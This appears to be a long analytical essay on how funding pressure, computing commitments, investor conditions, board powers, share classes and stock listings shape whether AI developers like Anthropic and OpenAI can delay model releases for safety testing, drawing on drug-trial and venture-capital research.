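Drug development is the closest parallel that has been measured, because drug companies must repeatedly decide whether a product is ready for the next stage. In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) followed 235 cancer drug candidates that publicly traded companies began testing on people between 1990 and 2002. Phase I trials are small and mainly test safety. Phase II trials also test whether the drug works, and Phase III trials can involve thousands of patients.

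The study compared established drug companies with early-stage companies, defined as those with annual revenue of $30 million or less. Most of the early-stage companies had no drug on the market and only one or two in development. The study then split the early-stage companies by whether they had at least $30 million in cash.

| | Established companies | Early-stage, less cash | Early-stage, more cash |
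|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates in Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Share that moved to Phase II within two years | 45.3% | 50.9% | 75.6% |
| Share of those that moved to Phase III within three years | 34.9% | 25.0% | 3.2% |

Early-stage companies took 61.4 percent of their candidates into Phase II, but the candidates they chose were weaker. Tumours shrank in about 6 percent of their Phase II patients, compared with 12 percent at established companies. Among candidates that reached Phase II within two years, US regulators eventually approved 8.5 percent of those from early-stage companies and 28.6 percent of those from established ones.

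Guedj and Scharfstein explain the difference with a simple rule. A manager should continue if *pX* − *I* is at least *A*, where *p* is the chance of success, *X* is the payoff, *I* is the cost of the next trial and *A* is what the company could get by stopping. But managers also have private benefits, such as their jobs and the value of their specialised knowledge. If these are worth *b*, they will continue whenever

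*pX* − *I* + *b* ≥ *A*

The head of a large company who stops work on a drug can keep the job and move the money to another drug, whereas stopping may end a company that has only one.

Small companies do not appear to have been taking bolder bets for larger payoffs. Their drugs were about as novel as those of established companies, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for novelty and market size. The drugs that small companies did launch also sold less, averaging $12.7 million in the first year against $99.7 million for established companies, although there were only seven of them.

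These results support only part of the argument about runway. A developer with a single flagship model may well be reluctant to hold it back. But the companies with more cash pushed weak candidates forward most often, while those with less cash behaved much like established companies. Guedj and Scharfstein argue that a company short of money has to persuade outsiders to pay for the next trial, and outsiders won't pay to test a weak candidate. By that logic, a large funding round could make an AI developer less careful by freeing it from outside scrutiny.

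Moving a drug into its next trial costs money, but releasing an AI model can bring money in. A drug company short of cash therefore has a reason to stop, while an AI developer has a reason to sell what it has. Mace (2023) found in *The Real Effects of Equity Markets on Innovation* that drug companies abandoned early-stage projects after short-term falls in the stock market. Long-term safety research also brings in no money soon, so an AI developer short of cash might cut it early.

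Delay can also make a project harder to stop. *Excess Commitment in R&D* (Guenzel and Liu, 2023) reports that drug companies became more likely to continue to the next phase when trials took unexpectedly long or exchange rates made them unexpectedly expensive. If AI developers behave the same way, three more months of testing might reveal a problem but also make managers less willing to cancel the release over it.

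None of this research settles what venture investors would do. Guedj and Scharfstein left out 65 candidates from private companies partly because venture capital would have complicated the comparison. They suggest that investors who pay in stages might stop weak projects sooner, or might push them into later trials to prepare the company for a stock-market listing.

### What investors in AI have asked for

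Investors have also divided some of the largest AI financings into parts. The conditions they attached mostly concern revenue, computing capacity and corporate structure.

| Commitment | Condition | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank to OpenAI, up to $40 billion (2025) | OpenAI had to restructure by the end of 2025, or the total could fall to $20 billion | OpenAI restructured in October; SoftBank and its co-investors completed the investment in December |
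| Nvidia to OpenAI, up to $100 billion (2025) | Nvidia would pay as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt of Nvidia systems | The plan was a letter of intent; Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in early 2026 instead |
| Amazon to Anthropic, $5 billion at once and up to $20 billion later (2026) | The later money depended on commercial milestones | About $5 billion of the later money seems to have arrived by November |
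| Google to Anthropic, up to $30 billion (2026) | Google could tie the money to revenue targets | $10 billion remained available after Anthropic's listing |
| AMD to Anthropic, up to $5 billion (2026) | AMD would pay as Anthropic received and deployed its chips | AMD paid half at the listing |

Anthropic's published contracts show that Amazon's milestones involve computing capacity, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Amazon had invested $8 billion before this agreement and $5 billion at its start, and its total had reached about $18 billion by the listing, which suggests that about $5 billion of the milestone money had arrived. Amazon also split its investment in OpenAI, agreeing in February 2026 to put in $15 billion first and $35 billion once OpenAI met certain conditions.

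A revenue target can make delaying a release more expensive. If a delay makes Anthropic miss a target, it could lose funding from Google as well as the sales. Outsiders can't tell how large this effect is because Anthropic redacted the targets.

SoftBank's condition affected safety less directly. It gave OpenAI a financial incentive of up to $20 billion to finish a restructuring that also removed the cap on investors' returns. Supporters of the cap had seen it as a limit on the pressure to put profit first.

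No published condition in these deals makes payment depend on a safety result. The redacted passages could contain one, but US rules let a company withhold only terms that it considers both immaterial and confidential. To withhold a safety condition on billions of dollars, Anthropic would have had to decide that the condition was immaterial to investors.

Investors also tend to drop their conditions when they are keen to invest. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Google and AMD bought $12.5 billion of shares when Anthropic listed and counted them toward the investments they had already promised. Anthropic therefore received that money without having to meet the remaining conditions.

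### Paying for safety results

An investor could hold back part of a round until a developer meets a safety condition. The obvious condition is a good result, such as an outside evaluator's finding that a model won't help a novice make a biological weapon. Paying for such a result would encourage the window dressing that Cornelli and Yosha describe. The developer would want an easy test and a friendly evaluator, and could train the model to pass without making it safer. A developer that failed would also go without the money just when it needed to fix something.

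Paying for the testing itself might work better. The contract could require investors to release the money once an independent group had tested the model for an agreed time, with full access, and sent its findings to the board, whatever they were. A developer would then not lose the funding if the tests found a problem. It could still ignore the findings, so the contract might also require it to answer each serious one in writing before releasing the model.

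Anthropic's contracts with the chip company Broadcom contain two terms that investors could copy. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, in place of rent for equipment, and Anthropic can't draw the money as cash. A cloud company could similarly give a developer computing time reserved for the developer's safety staff, although the developer might respond by cutting the time it already gave them. The notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. A lender could likewise charge a higher rate to a developer that released a model without the agreed tests. Sustainability-linked loans already tie their interest rates to environmental or social targets.

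The hardest part is finding an investor who would enforce the condition. A fund that wants a quick release can usually waive a condition that exists for its own benefit. An independent body with the power to refuse a waiver would solve this, but a developer with many willing investors could choose one who asked for less. Evidence from the drug industry also suggests that even an expert partner with money at stake may not make a company more selective. In Guedj and Scharfstein's sample, 62.5 percent of the early-stage companies' drug candidates had a larger partner, which typically helped to pay for the trials, and those candidates were about as likely to enter Phase II as the rest.

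### When computing contracts replace runway

Anthropic isn't short of cash. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's listing documents, it had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion. In the first half of the year, it took in $3.9 billion more than it spent. The November listing then brought in about $117 billion after costs.

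But Anthropic owes $900.9 billion under purchase and lease agreements, mostly for computing power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, which would not quite cover the first year's commitments, even before salaries and other costs. The cash could cover the commitments for about three and a half years with no revenue, but the payments will average more than $100 billion a year through 2030.

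Anthropic owes some of this money whether or not it uses the capacity, an arrangement known as take-or-pay. Many of its customers, by contrast, can reduce their use or cancel with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic told investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. In June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services, while Anthropic had committed to buy at least about $265.6 billion.

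Staging lets investors stop paying, but a developer that signs a take-or-pay contract has to keep paying. Suppose the invented developer with 36 months of cash signs a contract that adds $100 million a month to its spending from month 18. It has half of its $1.8 billion left by then, which will last only six more months without new revenue. Its runway shrinks from 36 months to 24, and it needs results by month 20 instead of month 32. If it releases the model in month 15, it has five months to show that customers will pay for it. A new funding round would extend the runway, but the monthly payments would continue.

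Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) give one of the lower totals, $417 billion, in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. In *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), Global Data Center Hub breaks the October figures into parts and warns that some of them overlap.

| Published figure | What it counts | Source |
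|---|---|---|
| $265.6 billion | Fixed or minimum purchases at the end of June | Global Data Center Hub |
| $321.4 billion | Leases signed by the end of June but not yet started | Global Data Center Hub |
| $417 billion | Future leases for computing and infrastructure | Hoffman and colleagues |
| At least $475 billion | Future cloud purchases from major partners | Kahn |
| Up to $750 billion | Those purchases plus chip leases | Kahn |
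| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz's rounded total for computing | Mowshowitz |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase and lease obligations in the November filing | EconoTimes |

The totals differ partly because Anthropic added about $245 billion of minimum obligations after June, which the first two rows don't include. The other rows differ mainly in whether they count cloud purchases, leases or both. The $900.9 billion figure is the most complete, but the $70.7 billion due within a year is a better guide to the pressure on the next release.

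Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company planned for a growth rate near the bottom tenth of possible outcomes, so that it could still pay its bills if demand disappointed. Anthropic has taken on most of its current commitments since then.

The pressure is also weaker while computing power is scarce. Anthropic says that its customers want more than it can supply, so delaying a new model needn't leave its machines idle. It can run older models on them or use them for safety research, although testing then takes computing time from paying customers. A developer may also be able to rent out capacity it doesn't need. Anthropic, for example, pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for the use of a data centre in Memphis. In a slump, developers would all have spare capacity at the same time and few buyers for it, but would still owe the same payments.

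## Who can order a delay: boards, votes and special share classes

A developer with heavy bills can still hold a model back if someone there has the authority to do it. The chief executive normally decides when to release a model, so anyone else who wants a delay needs some power over the company.

Venture contracts deal with three powers separately. Whoever controls the board can take action, such as hiring a new chief executive or ordering a delay. Protective provisions let certain shareholders veto specific steps, usually including selling the company, issuing shares that rank ahead of theirs and rewriting the charter, the document that sets out the rights of each class of shareholders. Investors can also refuse to put money into the next funding round. The usual vetoes protect the value of an investor's shares and don't cover product releases. An investor who wants to speed up or stop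 a model's release therefore has to persuade the directors or hint that the money may run out.

### How control moves between founders and investors

*Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003), by the economists Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, examines how contracts divided these powers in 213 investments that 14 venture firms made in 119 companies. The contracts set the rights to profits, board seats, votes and liquidation payments separately, so an investor could have a large claim on profits and few seats on the board. Many also made control depend on results, for example by giving investors a majority of the board if earnings fell below a stated figure. Investors generally took full control of companies that did badly. At companies that did very well, they kept their share of the profits but gave up most of their control.

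Under this pattern, investors would have the most power over AI developers that are falling behind and are least able to extend testing. Founders would make the decision at a developer that is far ahead, and they could wait if they wanted to.

Investors have given up much of their formal control over startups. *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle* (Michael Ewens and Nadya Malenko) found that investors controlled 60 percent of startup boards after the second funding round in 2003, but only 25 percent in 2013. Investors at most startups therefore can't outvote a founder who wants to delay a product. If they force a release, they must do it mainly through money and persuasion.

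### The OpenAI board crisis

OpenAI's board had unusually strong formal power when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. The directors ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and no investor had a seat or a vote. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, yet it learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was returning as chief executive and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

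The charter gave investors no vote, but they had other ways to pressure the board. Microsoft supplied the computing power that OpenAI needed to train and run its models. It offered jobs to Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and then to any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take those jobs unless the board resigned. The directors could legally refuse to resign, but they might then have governed a company with almost no staff.

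The employees also had money at stake. The venture firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation earlier that year. The deal was in doubt while Altman was gone and went ahead after he returned. A pending sale gives everyone who hopes to sell a reason to oppose anything that might put off the buyers.

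Nobody can tell how many employees signed because of the share sale. Many admired Altman or feared that the company would collapse, and the board had told them very little about why it fired him. Once most of the staff had signed, refusing would also have been uncomfortable.

The dispute also wasn't about delaying a model. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to disagreement over product safety or the pace of development. The review found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct did not oblige them to act. A board that held back one model for two months and published its reasons would ask much less of its staff and investors, and might well succeed where the 2023 board failed. But it would face the same problem if employees could go elsewhere and a supplier was willing to equip them.

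### OpenAI since October 2025

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation received about 26 percent of the shares in the new public benefit corporation, and Microsoft about 27 percent. Because the foundation's right to choose directors doesn't depend on the size of its stake, the company can sell more shares without giving investors control of the board.

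The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee charities and could have challenged the restructuring in court. They agreed not to, on several conditions:

- When the company's directors decide a question of safety or security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety and security committee can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model would otherwise be fit to release.
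- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, and can observe the company's board meetings.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The committee's power suits a dispute over a release much better than the 2023 board's power to dismiss people did, because the committee can hold back one model while Altman and the staff stay in their jobs. Employees would have less reason to revolt, and investors would find it harder to argue that the company was about to collapse.

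The committee's independence is less secure. At the time of the restructuring, everyone on the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the board of the company it supervises, including Altman. OpenAI agreed that within a year the foundation would have at least two directors who weren't on the company's board, but two people can't outvote the rest, and a board normally chooses the members of its own committees. If the committee halted an important model, the foundation's other directors would have to decide whether to support that decision.

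### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic divided control among more groups when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
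| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1 percent of general shareholder votes | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The offering closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). Buyers of Class A shares got little say in the company. Together, these shares carry at most 49.9 percent of the general vote, however many exist (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Amazon and Google can sell their non-voting shares to an unaffiliated buyer, who would generally receive voting Class A shares.

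Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes before the company prepared to list, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, so the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave them with about 2 percent of the company but still 50.1 percent of the vote.

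With such a small stake, the founders would have less to gain from rushing a model, and less to lose from a disaster, than people who owned half of the company. But each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at the listing price. The fifth that each would keep would still be worth about $4 billion, so the pledge probably doesn't change their attitude to risk much.

The founders have to act as a group to use Class F. Lichtenberg reports that if most of them can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. A disagreement among the founders could therefore let outside shareholders decide. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

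Anthropic plans to divide its board after that into three groups of similar size that serve three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. This would slow a hostile buyer, who could replace only some of the directors in any one year. The trust would still choose most of the board.

### How the trust could stop a release

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, who are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, reports that the trust can stop company decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the registration statement gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. These accounts are compatible because the trust can stop a release by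 choosing directors who will vote to stop it.

The trust chooses four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes normally decide the other three. If the founders' three directors all want to release a model, the trust's directors can delay it only if all four vote to.

The trust had filled only three of its four seats by late October. The fourth had been empty since the software executive Jay Kreps resigned in May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The other three directors were the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, the company's president; and Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. The board could therefore split three to three. Under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. Until the trust filled the fourth seat, its directors were not a majority, and Dario Amodei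 might have had the deciding vote on whether to delay a model.

The trust can also replace directors, but its power over one of its four seats, held by a "designated" director, is limited. The board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for that seat and put the question to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. If the trust lost the seat, it would be sure of only three of the seven directors.

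So in a serious dispute, employees could decide whether the trust kept its majority. Mowshowitz similarly concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, also sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally expects such committees to be independent, but KSL explains that Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over the board.

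OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to defeat their board. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote on one important seat, which they can use without putting the company at risk. Whether this vote helps safety depends on what the employees want. Many joined because they worry about AI, and they may know more about a model's faults than any trustee. But they also own shares, which could lose value if there were a long delay.

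### From an investor override to a founder and employee override

The trust began with less power and answered to different people. At first it could choose one of five directors, then two, then three as time passed or the company raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by John Morley and other lawyers who worked on the design. The trustees were also entitled to advance notice of certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or transferring a majority of the company's shares, according to loops.

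Under that design, a supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers. In 2024, some critics suspected that this made the trust powerless, since the investors it was supposed to restrain might be able to rewrite its rules. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis from that year, found the charter more reassuring than its author had expected. Changing the charter's provisions on the trust required at least 75 percent of the board, or four directors out of five, so a trust that had chosen three could expect to block the change. But the trust also operated under a separate agreement that Anthropic had not published. Morley and colleagues wrote that the company and some groups of long-standing shareholders could enforce this agreement, and the 2024 analysis raised the concern that they could use it to get around the trustees.

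If a shareholder supermajority, counted by general voting power, can still amend the trust, outside investors have been unable to form one without the founders since the listing, because the founders control 50.1 percent of that power. Amazon and Google can't contribute votes toward that supermajority. The most plausible challenge to the trust now comes from inside the company.

Ending the trust looks harder than overruling it on one seat. The charter before the listing, loops notes, let Anthropic convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. loops presumed that the private agreement also let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. The October filing allows for the possibility that Class T will disappear or pass to someone who isn't bound by Anthropic's mission. Even then, according to KSL, directors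 would have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose.

That duty would be a weak substitute for the trust. The law doesn't tell directors how much weight to give the company's purpose, or the people it affects, against shareholders' interests. Shareholders in a listed Delaware company can sue over this balance if they own at least $2 million of its shares. People who own no shares can't sue under this rule, even if a model harms them. Judges also accept almost any informed decision by directors who have no personal stake, so a court is unlikely to order a delay.

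### Weiss's doubts about aligned structures

Anthropic defends the trust as a check on financial pressure. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an effort to give directors the "accountability and incentives" to balance profit against the public benefit when their decisions will have effects far beyond the company. The trustees own no shares, so they can support a delay that would cost investors billions. They also choose their own successors, which makes it hard for investors to get friendlier trustees appointed.

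Some AI startups give outsiders some control, limit investors' profits or choose an unusual legal form so that public interests come before profit. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the legal scholar Gad Weiss doubts that these arrangements will protect the public. Weiss argues that people who supply a startup's money, computing power or expertise can pressure its outside directors without outvoting them. Even directors who care only about the public may give in if they expect the startup to fail otherwise.

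This argument describes OpenAI's crisis well. It also applies to Anthropic, where Google and Amazon have no votes but supply much of the computing power, as well as money, some of it conditional. But Anthropic is in a stronger position than OpenAI was in 2023. It has far more cash, and it buys computing power from several rival suppliers, so no single partner could easily halt its work.

Weiss also separates conflicts of interest from lack of competence. A director may approve a dangerous model because it will make money, or because they don't understand the danger. Appointing trustees who hold no shares solves only the conflict of interest. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, an essay published soon after the OpenAI crisis, the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita similarly argues that freeing directors from shareholders doesn't ensure that they will have the incentives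 or the knowledge to protect society.

Anthropic's trustees illustrate this concern. The company says the trust brings together expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In October its four members were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. None is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees can hire advisers or choose expert directors, but they would still have to judge whether a warning about a model justified a fight with the people who built it.

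Limits on profit work differently, because they change what investors want instead of who can outvote them. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money. The fund in the earlier example preferred the fast plan because of its better chance of $1 billion. A cap of 100 times its $20 million investment would let it keep $2 billion, so the cap would change nothing. With a cap of 10 times, or $200 million, the values in millions of dollars become:

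- careful: 0.05 × 200 + 0.60 × 20 = 22
- fast: 0.08 × 200 + 0.12 × 20 = 18.4

The fund now prefers the careful plan, as it would with any cap below 16 times its money. But Weiss points out that investors whose profits are capped also gain less from safety work that pays off later. If extra testing raised the chance of the $1 billion result by one percentage point, it would be worth $10 million to the fund without the cap and $2 million with it. A cap may also have little effect on investors such as Microsoft, which can profit by selling computing power to the developer.

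Weiss is equally sceptical about unusual legal forms, such as the public benefit status that reports on Anthropic's listing present as protection against investor lawsuits. Weiss argues that directors of ordinary companies can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly claim that it will benefit shareholders in the long run, and that judges rarely second-guess them. If so, founders have little reason to blame the law for a rushed release.

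### Whether ordinary startups will copy them

Weiss expects the drawbacks of unusual structures to outweigh the benefits for most AI startups, because they may scare away investors and skilled staff. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised more private money than almost any other companies in history, so these structures don't deter everyone. But investors competed to fund both companies, and a startup with a single hesitant investor can't easily insist on a trust.

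Investors also seem to object more to limits on their profits than to limits on their control. SoftBank conditioned up to $20 billion of its investment on a restructuring in which OpenAI removed its profit cap. Anthropic kept its trust through a series of very large funding rounds and then through its sale of shares to the public. Investors may have accepted the trust because it did not limit their profits and they no longer controlled most startup boards anyway.

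Investors have also become used to having few votes in listed companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Founders usually kept the extra votes. Ordinary startups are therefore more likely to copy Anthropic's Class F than its Class T.

### Developers that founders control

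xAI is the clearest case of control by one person. No combination of other shareholders in its parent company, SpaceX, can outvote Elon Musk. xAI had registered as a public benefit corporation, but it gave up that status in 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI over its alleged departure from its mission. A public purpose that a founder can delete does little to bind that founder.

Safe Superintelligence has published little about its board, but its founder, Ilya Sutskever, appears to have a great deal of influence. According to news reports, Meta tried to buy the company in 2025 and Sutskever turned it down, so investors missed a chance to sell within about a year of its founding. At Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's vote on the board outweighed those of all the other directors combined, according to reports in 2025.

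AI developers inside large companies also answer to founders. Mark Zuckerberg holds about three-fifths of the votes in Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half of those in Alphabet. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for a legal structure that would give their lab more independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

| Developer | Who could hold back a model | Who could overrule or replace them |
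|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman, the company's board or the foundation's safety committee | The foundation's board |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei or a majority of the board | The trust, for four seats, and the founders, for three; employees may decide one of the trust's seats |
| xAI | Musk | Nobody without Musk's votes |
| Safe Superintelligence | Sutskever | Its board, about which little is public |
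| Thinking Machines Lab | Murati | Apparently no combination of other directors |
| Google DeepMind | Its own leaders or Alphabet's management | Alphabet's board, and in practice Page and Brin |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Nobody without Zuckerberg's votes |

Founder control helps safety if the main danger is pressure from investors. A founder with most of the votes can give up a year's revenue to test a model, and other shareholders can do little except sell. Anthropic's founders make this case for themselves in the registration statement, which calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their control also makes Anthropic less vulnerable to a future investor who buys up shares and demands faster releases.

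Founder voting control hurts safety if the founder is the one in a hurry, because no investor, director or trustee can insist on a delay, and employees can only protest or leave. Founders may also be poor judges of their own models, because people who have spent years building something want it to work. At Theranos, a blood-testing startup that misled patients and investors, the founder held nearly all the votes and the board failed to stop her.

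Competition, wealth or a falling share price could also make a founder less cautious long after investors have given up the votes they would need to object. Anthropic's trust partly guards against this because it can choose a majority of the board whatever the founders want. OpenAI's safety committee has a narrower role, but its power to halt a model is easier to use.

A founder-controlled developer could adopt a similar rule without giving up control of anything else. Anthropic already has a board committee on safety and risk. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, who both hold seats that the trust fills. If such a committee could delay a model's release for 60 days and had to publish its reasons, the founders would keep their votes but would have to defend a risky release before it happened.

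## The need for an exit, and what a stock-market listing changes

Founders who hold most of the votes can ignore an impatient investor, but they can't extend a venture fund's life. Limited partners insist on a fixed term so that the managers can't keep their money indefinitely. The limited partners may agree to an extra year or two, and a fund can sometimes sell its stake to another fund, but otherwise it needs the company to be sold or listed.

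### How a deadline shortens a fund's horizon

According to Barrot (2014), in *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms*, a deadline can make a fund short-sighted when insiders know much more about a company than buyers do and that gap closes only as results appear. But if buyers can see what the company is worth, the fund can sell halfway through a long project and still get a fair price for the unfinished work.

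Safety research may be especially hard for buyers to judge. Suppose a research programme costs $50 million, spread evenly over four years, and will add $120 million to a developer's value when complete. A fund has to sell after two years, when the developer has spent $25 million. Buyers who understood the programme would pay an extra $95 million, its final value less the remaining cost, and the current shareholders would come out $70 million ahead. Buyers who couldn't judge it might pay only an extra $10 million, leaving those shareholders $15 million worse off. A fund that expects such buyers will want to cancel the programme even though it is worth finishing.

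Barrot looked for signs of this pressure in the investments of 3,435 venture funds between 1980 and 2010. Compared with funds in their first three years, older funds chose companies that were on average 3.5 years older and had already raised half a round more. The effect was weaker when stock markets were booming and stronger among experienced managers. Corporate-owned funds and "evergreen" funds, which reinvest their proceeds, usually have no deadline, and their choices did not change as the funds aged. This makes it more likely that the deadline caused the shift in other funds. It also suggests that Amazon and Google are under less of this pressure than venture funds.

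These results concern which companies a fund picks, not how it treats the ones it already owns. Barrot also cites a 2011 survey in which nearly 40 percent of venture firms had moved money away from companies working on important therapies because American drug approval took so long. A fund invests elsewhere because it can't shorten a drug trial that the law requires, but it can press an AI developer to shorten a test that the developer runs by choice.

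Researchers disagree about how companies fare when a venture fund backs them late in its life. Montag, Haran Rosen and colleagues, in *The Lifecycle of Venture Capital Funds*, find that startups backed early are more likely to reach a successful exit, partly because the fund has more money left for later rounds and monitors them more closely. Barrot found that investments experienced managers made later in a fund's life were slightly more likely to succeed. An ageing fund may choose safer companies but have less money and attention to give them.

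### Listing early to attract the next fund

Venture managers may also hurry a company onto the stock market to help themselves raise money from limited partners. A new venture firm has few successes to show these investors, and a listing is a visible one. Gompers (1996), in *Grandstanding in the venture capital industry*, tested this idea on 433 listings. Companies backed by young venture firms were about two years younger on average when they listed than those backed by older firms. Their shares were also more underpriced, meaning the price rose further above the offer price once trading began. The young firms had spent less time on the companies' boards and tended to time listings just before or during their own fundraising.

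Underpricing costs the existing owners money, so the pattern suggests that some managers accept a worse deal on one company to win commitments for the next fund. *Venture Capital and Underpricing* (Pinheiro, 2008) offers another explanation. A venture firm can look after only a few companies at once, so it may list one early to free its partners for a better opportunity. This theory predicts earlier listings during a wave of new technology, whatever the age of the venture firm. Some later tests on American listings support Gompers' idea, and others do not.

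Anthropic's enormous computing bills are a more obvious reason for it to sell shares than fund deadlines or grandstanding, neither of which explains its listing well. The company was about five years old, so a ten-year fund that invested at the start still had years to run.

### The listings of 2026

SpaceX, which owns xAI, set the record for an IPO in June by raising $75 billion. Anthropic broke it in November by selling about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising roughly $81.3 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Anthropic received about $117 billion in total, apparently because it also sold shares outside the public offering. Private investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, and the founders' reported holdings imply a value well above $1 trillion at the offer price. The shares closed at just over $97 on 19 November, their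 first day of trading, giving buyers in the offering a paper gain of about $14 billion. Ordinary members of the public could receive up to 20 percent of the shares, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*.

OpenAI submitted its draft filing on 8 June, a week after Anthropic, and plans to list in 2027, according to a PitchBook analyst note. The draft is still confidential, so investors can't yet compare OpenAI's warnings with Anthropic's.

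### What a listed company owes its shareholders

Shareholders in a listed company who want cash can sell their shares to other investors, so the company doesn't have to arrange an exit for them. But it must publish results every quarter and report major events promptly, and its shares have a new price every trading day.

A daily share price can make it more expensive to delay a release. Suppose a listed developer worth $1 trillion holds back a model for three months of testing and loses $3 billion of profit. Shareholders who believed its explanation would cut their valuation by about 0.3 percent. If they suspected that the model was a disappointment, they might cut it by 10 percent, or $100 billion. Employees' shares would lose value immediately. A private developer might not need a new valuation until its next funding round, and the model could be on sale by then.

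Expectations of growth make suspicion more likely. PitchBook estimated that Anthropic would need $345–450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify its $965 billion valuation. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue was about $67 billion, so revenue would have to grow at least fivefold, and justifying the price at listing would require even more growth.

Research on other listed companies suggests that the effect depends on who owns the shares. Barrot cites a 1998 study by Brian Bushee, which found that managers were more likely to cut research spending to reverse a fall in earnings when much of the company belonged to institutions that traded heavily. Philippe Aghion, John Van Reenen and Luigi Zingales, whom Barrot also cites, argue that institutional owners can encourage innovation by making managers less afraid that a failed project will end their careers.

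Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) comes closest to measuring the effect of listing itself. Companies that list differ from those that stay private, so Bernstein compared companies that completed a listing with others that filed for one and then withdrew. Some withdrew because the Nasdaq index fell soon after they filed, a reason unrelated to their research, which helps isolate the effect of listing. After listing, the quality of companies' own inventions fell, as measured by patents. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. But the listed companies also hired new inventors and bought more technology from outside.

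Patents are a poor measure of safety research, because much of it produces nothing to patent. The departures are more worrying for an AI developer, because a few experienced people may know how to find a model's faults. A listing can make those people rich enough to leave, although the financial security can also make them more willing to stay and argue.

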